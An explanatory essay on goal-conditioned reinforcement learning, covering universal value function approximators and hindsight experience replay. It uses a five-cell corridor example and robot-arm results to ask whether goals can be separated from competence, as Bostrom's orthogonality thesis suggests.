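# Hindsight relabeling and goal-conditioned policies as evidence that goals can be separated from competence

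## What it would mean for goals to be separate from competence

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Many such agents learn a single task. A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input along with its observations, so one set of weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) can serve many goals. An operator can ask a robot arm to push a block to the left edge of a table and then to the right edge without changing the weights.

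Engineers built goal-conditioned agents because retraining a robot for every task is wasteful, but these agents also bear on a philosophical claim. In 2012 Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds, roughly, that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what goals it might have. Bostrom argued from the range of possible minds, whereas goal-conditioned agents let researchers change a working system's goal and measure the effect on its skill. Whether this is evidence for the thesis depends on what "goal" and "separate" mean, and both terms have fairly exact meanings in reinforcement learning.

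### A corridor with five cells

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot's *state* is its situation, here the number of the cell it is in. It has two *actions*, left and right, and each moves it one cell unless a wall blocks it. These rules for how actions change the state are the *dynamics*. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 if it has reached the dock, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Always going right is a policy, and so is flipping a coin in every cell.

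The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step t onwards as

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k, A_k),$$

where T is the last step, R(S_k, A_k) is the reward at step k, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. The part of an episode's return that still lies ahead at a given step also has a name of its own, the return-to-go. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 3 and always goes right needs two steps and collects 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From cell 2 it needs three and collects 0.81.

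The *value function* V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. For the always-right policy, going right from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.9. Going left first wastes two steps, so its Q-value is 0.729. An agent that knows these Q-values can pick the action with the larger one without planning. The Q-value of going left from cell 3 equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of cell 2, or 0 + 0.9 × 0.81. This is a form of the Bellman equation, which many learning algorithms rely on because it lets an agent correct its estimate for one cell using its estimate for the next. Information about the dock therefore spreads backwards through the corridor.

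Now move the dock to cell 1. With the best policy for each position of the dock, the values are these:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, dock in cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | dock |
| Value, dock in cell 1 | dock | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The best action reverses in every cell between the two ends, but the dynamics stay the same. An agent that had learned only "go right" has to unlearn it, while one that had learned how the corridor works has just one new fact to learn. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar manipulation that psychologists use on animals. Experimenters move the water in a maze, and if a rat with minimal training stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there has a habit.

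### Sparse rewards and the problem of credit

The corridor's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it changes only when the robot reaches the dock. This hardly matters in a corridor of five cells, where a robot that starts in cell 1 and moves at random reaches the dock after 20 moves on average. In a corridor of 1,000 cells the average is 999,000 moves, although the direct walk takes 999. Until the robot first reaches the dock, every reward is 0, so it has nothing to learn from.

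A designer could reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, but rewards for intermediate steps can backfire. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. Much of the work on goal-conditioned robots therefore keeps the reward sparse. The usual reward, as in *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, is 0 if the distance between φ(s′) and the goal g is at most a small tolerance ε, and −1 otherwise. Here s′ is the state after the action, and φ extracts the part of the state that matters for the goal, called the *achieved goal*. For a robot pushing a block, this might be only the block's position. An arm that leaves the block a centimetre outside the tolerance gets the same −1 rewards as an arm that never touches it. Hindsight relabeling makes such episodes useful for training by replacing the recorded goal with one the episode achieved and recomputing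 the rewards.

When a learner wins after a huge number of decisions, it has to work out which of them led to the win. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described this *credit assignment problem* in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues treat it as estimating, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions at each step, but only the first choice determines whether it ends on the rewarded square. In a successful episode, the later actions also precede the reward but have no effect on it, and the agent can only learn this by comparing episodes in which the later choices differed.

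### What counts as a goal

Formally, a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is its reward function. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, generalized this into the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis is not quite true. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any finite environment like the corridor, there is a way to divide the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward function can reproduce if it depends only on the latest state and action.

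For example, suppose two rooms each have a red door and a blue door, every door leads to the other room, and the goal is to always choose the same color. If the reward depends only on the current room and the door chosen, a policy's value is the sum of one contribution from each room's choice. The values of red-red and blue-blue then add up to the same total as those of red-blue and blue-red, because both totals contain the same four contributions. So no such reward can rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. A reward that also depended on the previous door could do so.

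In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) showed exactly when a goal can be expressed as a reward on single steps. They define a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Such a preference can be expressed as a reward if and only if it satisfies the four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth, which says that adding the same experience to the start of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor.

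Their definition makes no reference to the environment, which matters for separating goals from skill. Bowling and colleagues object to behavioral definitions, which define an agent's goal by the policy it ought to follow, because specifying such a goal completely would already specify the competent behavior and leave little for intelligence to do. If a goal is instead a preference over histories, an agent can have it and still be very bad at achieving it.

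### The orthogonality thesis and the claims near it

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and does not imply wisdom or decency. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and maximizing the number of paperclips. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

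This is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. People often use the same name for two other claims, which should be named separately.

Practical separability is the claim that training can produce an agent whose goal can be changed without loss of skill, at an affordable cost. This claim could be false even if Bostrom's thesis is true. For example, a highly skilled paperclip maker and a highly skilled sand counter might both be possible, even if each needed its own extremely expensive training run and neither could be converted into the other.

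Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments for AI risk, defined process orthogonality as the thesis that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes. He doubts it, and thinks that most changes to a system affect both at once. There are partial exceptions. Putting a minus sign in the right place in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make it try to lose, and it would probably still be capable, though less so than when it played to win. Practical separability could hold even if process orthogonality is false. Every training update might change both an agent's skill and its handling of goals, yet the finished agent might still accept any goal in its range.

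Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defends a stronger version of the possibility claim, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form is that the agent's goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get paperclips. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble planning for it, and according to the strong form an agent that pursued paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well. The claim excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It requires only that some design work for each goal, not that every design suit every goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, instead use "weak" and "strong" to distinguish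 whether a pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment or in any. Some writers reject the separation of intelligence from values altogether, as in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026).

### Policies that take the goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), chooses an action from both the state and the goal. The idea goes back at least to work by Kaelbling in 1993, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). In the corridor, such a policy can be a single rule that moves right if g is greater than s and left if g is smaller. This rule reaches any cell given as g, and no particular destination is written into it.

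An agent's *goal space* is the set of goals it can be given, which its designers fix in advance. The corridor's goal space has five members and doesn't include "keep away from cell 3", though that is a valid goal. Pignatelli and colleagues list the forms that researchers have used for goals: a state, an image or other observation, a list of abstract features, a sentence in ordinary language, or a number for the return the agent should obtain. They also warn that these inputs can be ambiguous. For example, if the goal is a state, it is often unclear whether the agent should end there or merely pass through.

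Training aims for a high average return over many goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies a demanding version of this task, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior that contains no rewards. Because the agent doesn't know which goals it will face later, it must learn to reach any goal that occurs in the recordings.

In a goal-conditioned policy, g is an input that somebody supplies. Supplying it does not necessarily give the agent a final goal in Bostrom's sense, which is something the agent values for its own sake.

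### Four tests

Competence, too, is narrower than Bostrom's intelligence. It means how reliably an agent achieves the goal it is pursuing, measured by success rate or return. The corridor robot, for example, is perfectly competent though not at all intelligent. But competence can be measured, and four tests show how separate it is from the goal in a given system.

One test is to change the goal while keeping the agent's weights fixed. For example, an agent that reaches cell 5 on request can be asked to reach cell 1. The test should measure the success rate for each goal separately, because an average can hide an agent that ignores the requested goal. A robot that always moves right will succeed half the time if cells 1 and 5 are requested equally often, even though the request has no effect on its behavior.

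One test is to give the robot a goal that never occurred in training. Suppose the corridor robot is trained on cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, then asked to reach cell 3. A robot that follows the one-line rule passes, but one that has stored a separate route for each destination fails, even though the two behave the same on the four trained goals. How far the new goal lies from the trained ones matters a great deal. Cell 3 is between trained destinations, cell 9 of a longer corridor is beyond them, and "keep away from cell 3" is a different kind of request.

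*Performance can also change while the goal stays fixed.* Bostrom's picture has two axes, and the swaps above change only the goal. Longer training or a larger network may raise competence at the same goal. Some agents also accept a desired return as input, so a user can request a mediocre result. From cell 3, the corridor robot could meet a request for a return of 0.729 by stepping left once before heading for the dock. A badly trained robot that steps left by mistake gets the same 0.729. To tell them apart, one has to request 0.9 as well and see whether the robot still steps left.

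*Preparing for many goals can take more memory and reduce skill at each one.* In the five-cell corridor, a table for one destination needs an action for each of the other 4 cells, and a table for all five destinations needs 20 entries. With 1,000 cells, the tables need 999 and 999,000 entries. The one-line rule stays the same length in any corridor because the routes to different cells have so much in common. Real tasks presumably fall somewhere between the table and the rule. A fair test compares the general agent with a specialist that spends the same training time, data and network size on a single goal. If the specialist succeeds 95 percent of the time on that goal and the general agent 60 percent, the general agent has given up some skill at that goal to handle the others.

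## Universal value functions: one network that scores states for many goals

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) looked for an approach between keeping a separate table for each destination and writing a single rule by hand. They trained one neural network, V(s, g), to estimate the value of state s for goal g, and called it a universal value function approximator (UVFA). If an agent can predict where each action leads, it can move to the neighboring state with the highest value for the current goal.

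### Learning about one goal while pursuing another

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, had already presented a learning method for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. The method, DG-learning, estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. After each move from s to a new state s′, it shifts the estimate towards

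$$1 + \min_{a'} DG(s', a', g),$$

which is the step just taken plus the best estimate from the new state.

This update works for any goal g, whichever one the agent was pursuing. Suppose the corridor robot is heading for cell 5 and moves from cell 3 to cell 4. The same move shows that going right from cell 3 is a poor way to reach cell 1, because it uses one step and leaves the robot three steps from cell 1. In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling updates the estimates for every possible goal after every move. The extra updates don't help with the current goal, but they let an agent learn to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. Hindsight experience replay later applied a related idea to robot arms.

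The table was very large. For a corridor of 1,000 cells with two actions, it has 2 million entries, and each move updates 1,000 of them. To shrink it, Kaelbling had the agent aim for nearby landmarks until it got close to its goal. This version ran more than three times as fast and learned faster at first, but its final routes were somewhat worse.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) used many small learners, called demons, in place of one table. Each demon estimates a general value function, which its designer specifies with a policy, a reward, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward for stopping in a given state. One demon might predict how long a robot has before it hits a wall, and another might learn how to reach a light. All of them learn at the same time from whatever the robot does. This learning can be off-policy, meaning that the robot follows a different policy from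 the one a demon is learning about.

In one of their experiments, a wheeled robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximize the reading of a different sensor. All eight came close to the best possible readings. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight one after another would have taken about 200,000. But each demon had its own weights and learned only one goal, so adding a ninth sensor would have meant training a ninth demon from scratch, even if the new sensor was next to the eighth.

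### A table of states against goals

To see what the demons could have shared, it helps to put all the goals in one table. An overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), defines a goal by three things: a vector that can be fed to a network, a reward function, and a function that sets how much the future counts after each state. Schaul and colleagues call the two functions the pseudo-reward and the pseudo-discount, because they belong to the goal and can differ from the environment's own reward and discount. For the goal of entering a state g they are, in essence,

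$$R_g(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma_g(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = g \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The pseudo-discount of 0 at the goal means that nothing after arrival counts, as if the episode had ended there, though the robot may in fact carry on. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9 to the power d − 1, where d is the distance to the goal:

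| State | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Cell 3 | 0.9 | 1 | goal | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | goal | 1 |
| Cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | goal |

An agent with a fixed goal learns one column, and a horde needs one demon per column. A UVFA can approximate the whole table with far fewer parameters than the table has entries because the columns resemble one another. Suppose nobody has observed the robot going from cell 1 to cell 5, so the top right entry is missing. Cell 2 is worth 0.9 for goal 4 and 0.81 for goal 5, a ratio of 0.9. Cell 1 is also to the left of both goals, so the same ratio should apply. Its value for goal 4 is 0.81, so the missing entry should be 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

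### Embeddings for states and goals

Schaul and colleagues built this kind of inference into the network. One part, φ, turns the state into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers, and a separate part, ψ, does the same for the goal. The output is usually the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For cells to the left of the goal, lists with a single number are enough. If state s gets the number 0.9^(−s) and goal g gets 0.9^(g−1), their product is 0.9^(g−s−1), which is exactly the value in the table. Cells to the right of the goal follow the mirror image of this formula, so a network that covers both sides needs longer lists.

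In their slides on the work, Schaul and colleagues report that training the network in two stages is 10 to 100 times faster than training it directly on examples of states, goals and values. The first stage starts with a table of the known values, with a row for each observed state and a column for each observed goal. Matrix factorization then finds a list of numbers for every row and every column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list is as close as possible to the known value in that cell. This stage doesn't use what the states and goals look like, so it can't handle a goal without a column. In the second stage, they train φ to produce the states' lists and ψ to produce the goals' lists from descriptions such as a picture of the grid. ψ can then produce a list for a new goal from its picture.

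The researchers measured success by *policy quality*, the average discounted reward the agent collects from all starting states, rescaled so that random behavior scores 0 and optimal behavior scores 1. In a small grid world with four rooms, policy quality reached the optimal level with quite short embeddings, while the errors in the values kept shrinking as the embeddings got longer. This can happen because an agent that follows values only needs them in the right order. If the network gives cells 1 to 4 the values 0.7, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.05 for goal 5, all four are wrong, but the robot still moves right at every step. Policy quality fell gradually as the researchers hid more of the table.

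### Held-out goals and a missing room

In those tests, every goal appeared in training with at least some states. Schaul and colleagues ran a harder test, with goals that never appeared in training, in Lava World, a grid with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. In a single 7-by-7 room, they trained a UVFA with seven-dimensional embeddings on a random half of the possible goals and tested it on the other half. They report a "useful level of quality" on the unseen goals. Because they picked the training goals at random, most unseen goals had trained goals nearby, so the network only had to interpolate.

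Schaul and colleagues also tested extrapolation in the four-room grid world, with all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. States and goals had the same kind of description, so φ and ψ could share their first layers, and what φ learned about the fourth room's cells as states could help ψ treat them as goals. Policy quality in the fourth room was 24 percent, plus or minus 8, which is clearly better than random but only about a quarter of the way to optimal. The paper describes the resulting policy as likely to reach the goals. This is consistent with the low score, since a slow route to a goal earns less than a direct one.

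The corridor shows why the two results differ so much. Suppose a network has learned goals 2 and 4 but not goal 3, and estimates the values for goal 3 by averaging the other two. For cell 1 it gets (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905, close to the true value of 0.9. Now suppose the corridor has nine cells, and a network trained on goals 1 to 5 must score states for goal 9. If it falls back on the nearest goal it was trained on, it uses the values for goal 5. The robot correctly moves right in cells 1 to 4, but from cells 6, 7 and 8 it heads back to cell 5. The values for goal 5 don't distinguish cell 9 from a cell slightly beyond 5, so the network needs some other source of information to get this right.

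In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) attribute a UVFA's generalization to its network's ability to interpolate. They distinguish this from other ways of handling new tasks, such as successor features, which predict what an agent will encounter under a given policy.

Newer methods also struggle with goals far from those they were trained on. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simulated robots on goals in one quadrant of the workspace and tested them on goals throughout it. Both a standard method and one with rotational symmetry built into the network performed worse than when trained on the whole workspace, but the symmetric network did better. For that network, a target in another quadrant is a rotated copy of one it has already learned, so the symmetry its designers assumed makes up for some of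 the missing training data.

### When nearby cells are many steps apart

Interpolation also depends on what the network treats as near. Two points on opposite sides of a maze wall have almost the same coordinates, but the walk between them may be very long. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the values that an ordinary network had learned for a maze from recorded behavior. It gave high values to places just across a wall from the goal, as if the value had leaked through. They replaced its output with

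$$V(s, g) = -\lVert \varphi_S(s) - \varphi_G(g) \rVert,$$

the negative distance between the embeddings of the state and the goal. The network can then place two points far apart in the embedding space even if their coordinates are close. Schaul and colleagues had used a similar form in 2015, with γ raised to the power of the distance between embeddings.

Kang and colleagues tested their full method, LAVL, on simulated bodies in mazes of three sizes. These are the average success rates, in percent, for LAVL and for two earlier methods with ordinary networks:

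| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL: ordinary network | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| HIQL: ordinary network that also sets subgoals | 87 | 51 | 21 |
| LAVL: embedding distances and subgoals | 94 | 85 | 85 |

Subgoals account for much of the gain in the medium maze, but HIQL still fails about four times out of five in the giant maze. The embedding distances don't explain all of the remaining gain, because LAVL also penalizes abrupt changes in value between neighboring states. In one giant maze, that penalty alone raised success from 35 to 95 percent.

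### Learning the values from experience

In the Lava World and four-room tests above, the researchers gave the network correct values, but a robot has to learn from its own experience. Schaul and colleagues first handled this by having a horde of demons learn some of the values, then building the UVFA from the demons' estimates. They tried this on the Atari game Ms Pacman, where eating each pellet was a separate goal, described to the network by the pellet's two screen coordinates. They trained 150 demons on the game's screen images and built the UVFA from 29 of them. Then they compared the UVFA's values for five other pellets with the values those pellets' demons had learned. The value maps looked alike, but the researchers compared only five goals and gave no score for the match. They also described the resulting play as "decent", based on preliminary experiments for which they reported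 no measurements.

A UVFA can also learn without demons, by *bootstrapping*, which means correcting one estimate with another. For a recorded step and a goal g, the target for Q(s, a, g) is

$$R_g(s, a, s') + \gamma_g(s') \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g).$$

This is Q-learning with a goal added, and as in Kaelbling's method, one step of experience can train the estimates for every goal. In a Lava World with two rooms of 10 by 10 cells, the new method didn't reach optimal behavior, but it generalized well as long as training included about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs. It was also prone to instability, because an error in one estimate can spread to other states and goals.

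Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained goal-conditioned value functions by bootstrapping on a much simpler problem, an empty 8-by-8 grid with a reward only at the goal. On average, the agents reached the goal from 44 percent of the combinations of start and goal, although they had 16 steps and no route needs more than 14. Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed, and their success rates ranged from 26 to 67 percent.

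Dash traced the route from every cell to every goal to find out why some goals failed. An agent can only enter a goal from a neighboring cell, so if the policy moves away from the goal in each of those cells, the agent can't reach it from any starting point. Dash flagged the goals that the policy entered from at most half of their neighboring cells, and about 92 percent of them had low success. Other goals failed only from distant starting points, because the agent got stuck in a loop or at another cell on the way.

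Larger systems have done better. *Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues, 2018) trained a UVFA by bootstrapping in a 3D game, with no separate factorization stage. The agent moves through a room with 64 objects, and each goal is to collect one kind, such as chairs of a certain color. The network learns about all the training goals from the agent's experience, whichever goal the agent is pursuing. If the agent bumps into a balloon on its way to a chair, that counts as a success for the balloon goal.

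With 16 kinds of object, the agent learned all the goals together much faster than specialists did, counting the specialists' combined experience. The researchers treat specialists that each get a full share of experience as the upper limit on performance, so the result shows a saving in data but does not show that a general agent ends up more skilled. In another experiment, they trained an agent on 12 goals, and it also did well on 4 others without further training. Those 4 goals involved new combinations of shape and color, so the agent only had to recombine familiar features.

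An operator can also train an existing network further when a new goal is too far from the old ones. In a Lava World with three rooms, Schaul and colleagues compared a UVFA already trained on one set of goals with a new network of the same design. The trained UVFA performed well on the remaining goals after about 1,000 samples, while the new network needed about 100,000. This is probably their most encouraging result for practical separability, though it doesn't count the original training, and changing the goal this way requires changing the weights.

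### Goals as places to reach

All these results concern a narrow class of goals. In principle, g could stand for a set of states or any reward function, but Schaul and colleagues mostly used single states. They leave aside the "thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them. They also keep the dynamics fixed, and distinguish a new goal, which changes only the reward, from a new task, which may change how the world responds.

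Even with such narrow goals, the values for a few of them can contain much of what an agent needs for others. Someone who has the Q-values and the rewards can work out the next state from the Bellman equation. For example, if the corridor robot is in cell 4 and nobody knows what the action "right" does, its Q-value for goal 3 is 0.81. Dividing by 0.9 gives a next state with value 0.9, which could be cell 1 or cell 5. The Q-value for goal 1 is 0.6561, so the next state has value 0.729 for that goal, which is true only of cell 5.

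*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) applies this idea to MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. The researchers trained an agent on just four goals, all positions on the track, and extracted a model of the car's dynamics from its Q-values. They then tried the model on other kinds of goals, such as reaching a certain speed or getting to the top without ever going fast. They hypothesize that training on a few goals that concern only part of the state tends to produce an accurate model of all the variables connected to that part, but they leave testing this to later work. An agent with such a model could plan for a target speed, even though its Q-network accepts only positions as goals.

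## Hindsight experience replay: a robot arm that learns from missed targets

A UVFA can learn about any goal from any step of experience, but a researcher has to choose which goals to train it on. With a sparse reward, most choices are useless. Suppose a robot arm pushes a box towards a target and leaves it 20 cm short, so that every step earns −1. If the researcher scores the same steps against another random point on the table, every step will almost certainly earn −1 again. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) proposed scoring the steps against the point where the box ended up, which guarantees a success.

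"Hindsight Experience Replay" compares its method, HER, to learning hockey. A shot that misses to the right would have scored if the net had been further right, so the player can learn from it how to hit that spot. HER lets goal-conditioned agents learn from failures in the same way, and it is still the most common form of hindsight relabeling.

### The algorithm

HER needs two functions from its designers. The *goal predicate* f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g, and 0 otherwise. The other function, m(s), takes a state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. For the box, m(s) is just the box's position, the achieved goal. The reward is the usual sparse one, 0 if the state after the action satisfies g and −1 if it doesn't. Training then repeats four steps:

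1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and run an episode. The policy receives g at every step, and some random noise in its actions makes it try new things.
2. Store each step in the *replay buffer*, a large memory of past experience, as a record of the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the goal.
3. Choose one or more substitute goals g′. In the simplest version there is only one, m(s_T), the goal achieved in the last state of the episode. Store every step again with g′ in place of g and with the reward recomputed for g′.
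4. Draw random batches of records from the buffer, original and relabeled alike, and use them to correct the network's Q-values with the Bellman equation.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a target string. With three bits, suppose the start is 000 and the goal is 111. The agent flips bit 1, then bit 2, then bit 1 again, and ends at 010:

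| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | flip bit 2 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | flip bit 1 | 010 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, all three rewards are the same, so they don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. With 010 as the goal, the last record shows that flipping bit 1 in state 110 reaches the goal. The Bellman equation then carries this information back to the earlier steps. If reaching the goal ends the episode and γ = 0.9, the Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 at step 2 and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 at step 1.

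The agent took a detour, since flipping bit 2 at the start would have produced 010 immediately, for a Q-value of 0. After relabeling, the network can still learn to prefer this direct route, with its value of 0 rather than −1.9, once another record shows the agent flipping bit 2 in state 000. The relabeled episode supplies a reward to learn from, but Q-learning still has to find the best way of earning it.

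### Why a record can change its goal

In the example, the agent chose its actions to reach 111. A policy given the goal 010 would have acted differently, so the relabeled records come from behavior that doesn't match their goal. HER therefore requires an off-policy algorithm. Q-learning qualifies because its training target uses the best next action, whatever the agent did next. For the bit-flipping task, the researchers used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. For the robot arm, they used DDPG, an algorithm with one network that chooses movements and another that estimates their Q-values.

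The method also relies on the assumption that the goal affects the agent's actions but not the dynamics. Flipping bit 1 in state 110 gives 010 whether the goal is 111 or 010. The assumption would fail if, for example, a helper stood by the table, heard where the target was, and nudged the box towards it. A record of a light push sending the box far to the left, made while the target was on the left, would then be misleading for a target on the right.

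Where the premise holds, what an agent learns about friction or momentum while aiming at one target is equally true for every other target. This is probably the main reason to expect goals to be separable from competence in practice in goal-conditioned agents.

### From strings of bits to boxes

In the bit-flipping task, an episode with n bits lasts n steps. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible strings, and an untrained agent visits at most 13 of them after the start, so its chance of reaching the goal is at most about 1 in 630. With 40 bits the chance is at most 1 in 27 billion, so in practice the agent would never see a reward other than −1. DQN solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with relabeling.

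There are more than 10^15 strings of 50 bits, so the agent can't have practiced more than a tiny fraction of the goals and must have generalized to the rest. This is fairly easy because the agent can reach every goal by flipping any bit that differs from the target, a rule much like the one-line rule for the corridor. The result is strong evidence that relabeling overcomes sparse rewards, but weaker evidence that an agent can generalize across goals that have less in common.

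The robot tasks are harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues simulated an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and gave it three kinds of task:

- *Pushing*: with its fingers locked, the arm moves a box to a target within a 30 cm square on the table.
- *Sliding*: the arm hits a puck so that it slides across a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.
- *Pick-and-place*: the arm grasps a box and holds it at a target 10 to 45 cm up in the air.

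DDPG alone failed at all three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions helped a little with sliding but not with the other two. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The tolerances were generous, at 7 cm for pushing and pick-and-place and 20 cm for sliding. The researchers also made pick-and-place easier by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

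### Which goals to substitute

The last state of an episode is only one possible source of substitute goals. The researchers compared four strategies, three of which draw k substitute goals for each step:

| Strategy | Substitute goals for a step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The goal achieved at the end of the episode | Almost perfect at pushing and pick-and-place |
| Future | k goals achieved later in the same episode | Almost perfect at all three tasks with k = 4 or 8 |
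| Episode | k goals achieved at any time in the same episode | Almost perfect at pushing and pick-and-place |
| Random | k goals achieved at any time in training | Less reliable than the others |

In the three-bit example, the future strategy can replay step 2, from 100 to 110, with 110 or 010 as its goal. It can't use 100, which the agent had already left. The random strategy might pick a string from thousands of episodes earlier, and for most such strings the reward would still be −1. With k = 4, four of every five records are relabeled. Values of k above 8 made results worse because records with the original goals became too rare in the buffer.

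The substitute goals become harder without anyone planning it. At first the arm barely moves the box, so it learns to move the box to nearby points. As the arm improves, it leaves the box in more distant places, which become the next goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

### Rewards for getting closer

A natural alternative to relabeling is to reward the arm for bringing the box nearer to the target. The researchers tried several such rewards, some based on the remaining distance and some on the progress made in each step. DDPG failed at all three tasks with every one of these rewards, with or without HER. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

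For example, suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and the reward is minus the square of the remaining distance. If the arm leaves the box alone, it gets −400. If it makes a clumsy push that is equally likely to leave the box 10 cm or 30 cm away, it gets −100 or −900, which averages to −500. The arm therefore does better by leaving the box alone, even though it has to push the box to learn how. With the sparse reward, a clumsy push doesn't lower the reward, because the arm gets −1 whether the box is 20 cm or 30 cm away.

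In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) found that DDPG with HER could also learn from distance-based rewards on a revised set of arm tasks, though sparse rewards still worked best. They give two likely reasons. With sparse rewards, the Q-network only has to distinguish success from failure and need not model distances and rotations. Distance-based rewards also favor the most direct approach, although it may be better to grip an object firmly before turning it.

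The same report also introduced harder tasks for a simulated human-like hand with 24 joints, which had to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a requested orientation. HER did much better than DDPG alone on these tasks but didn't fully solve them. The pen was the hardest, since it easily falls out of the hand or gets stuck between the fingers. The report also notes that relabeling can, in theory, make an action look good when it succeeded by luck.

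### Training on many targets or on one

Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran the three tasks with the same target in every episode. HER again beat DDPG alone, but it learned more slowly than it had with varied targets. The researchers therefore recommend training on many goals even when only one matters.

This is the opposite of what the corridor tables suggested. Varied targets probably make the arm push the box in more varied ways, and everything it learns from those pushes carries over. However, the general agent was tested on random targets and the specialist on its own target, so the two scores measure slightly different things. The targets were also very similar, all of them points in a small region in front of the same arm. The result supports practical separability for goals of that kind, but it's unclear how far it extends to goals that call for different skills.

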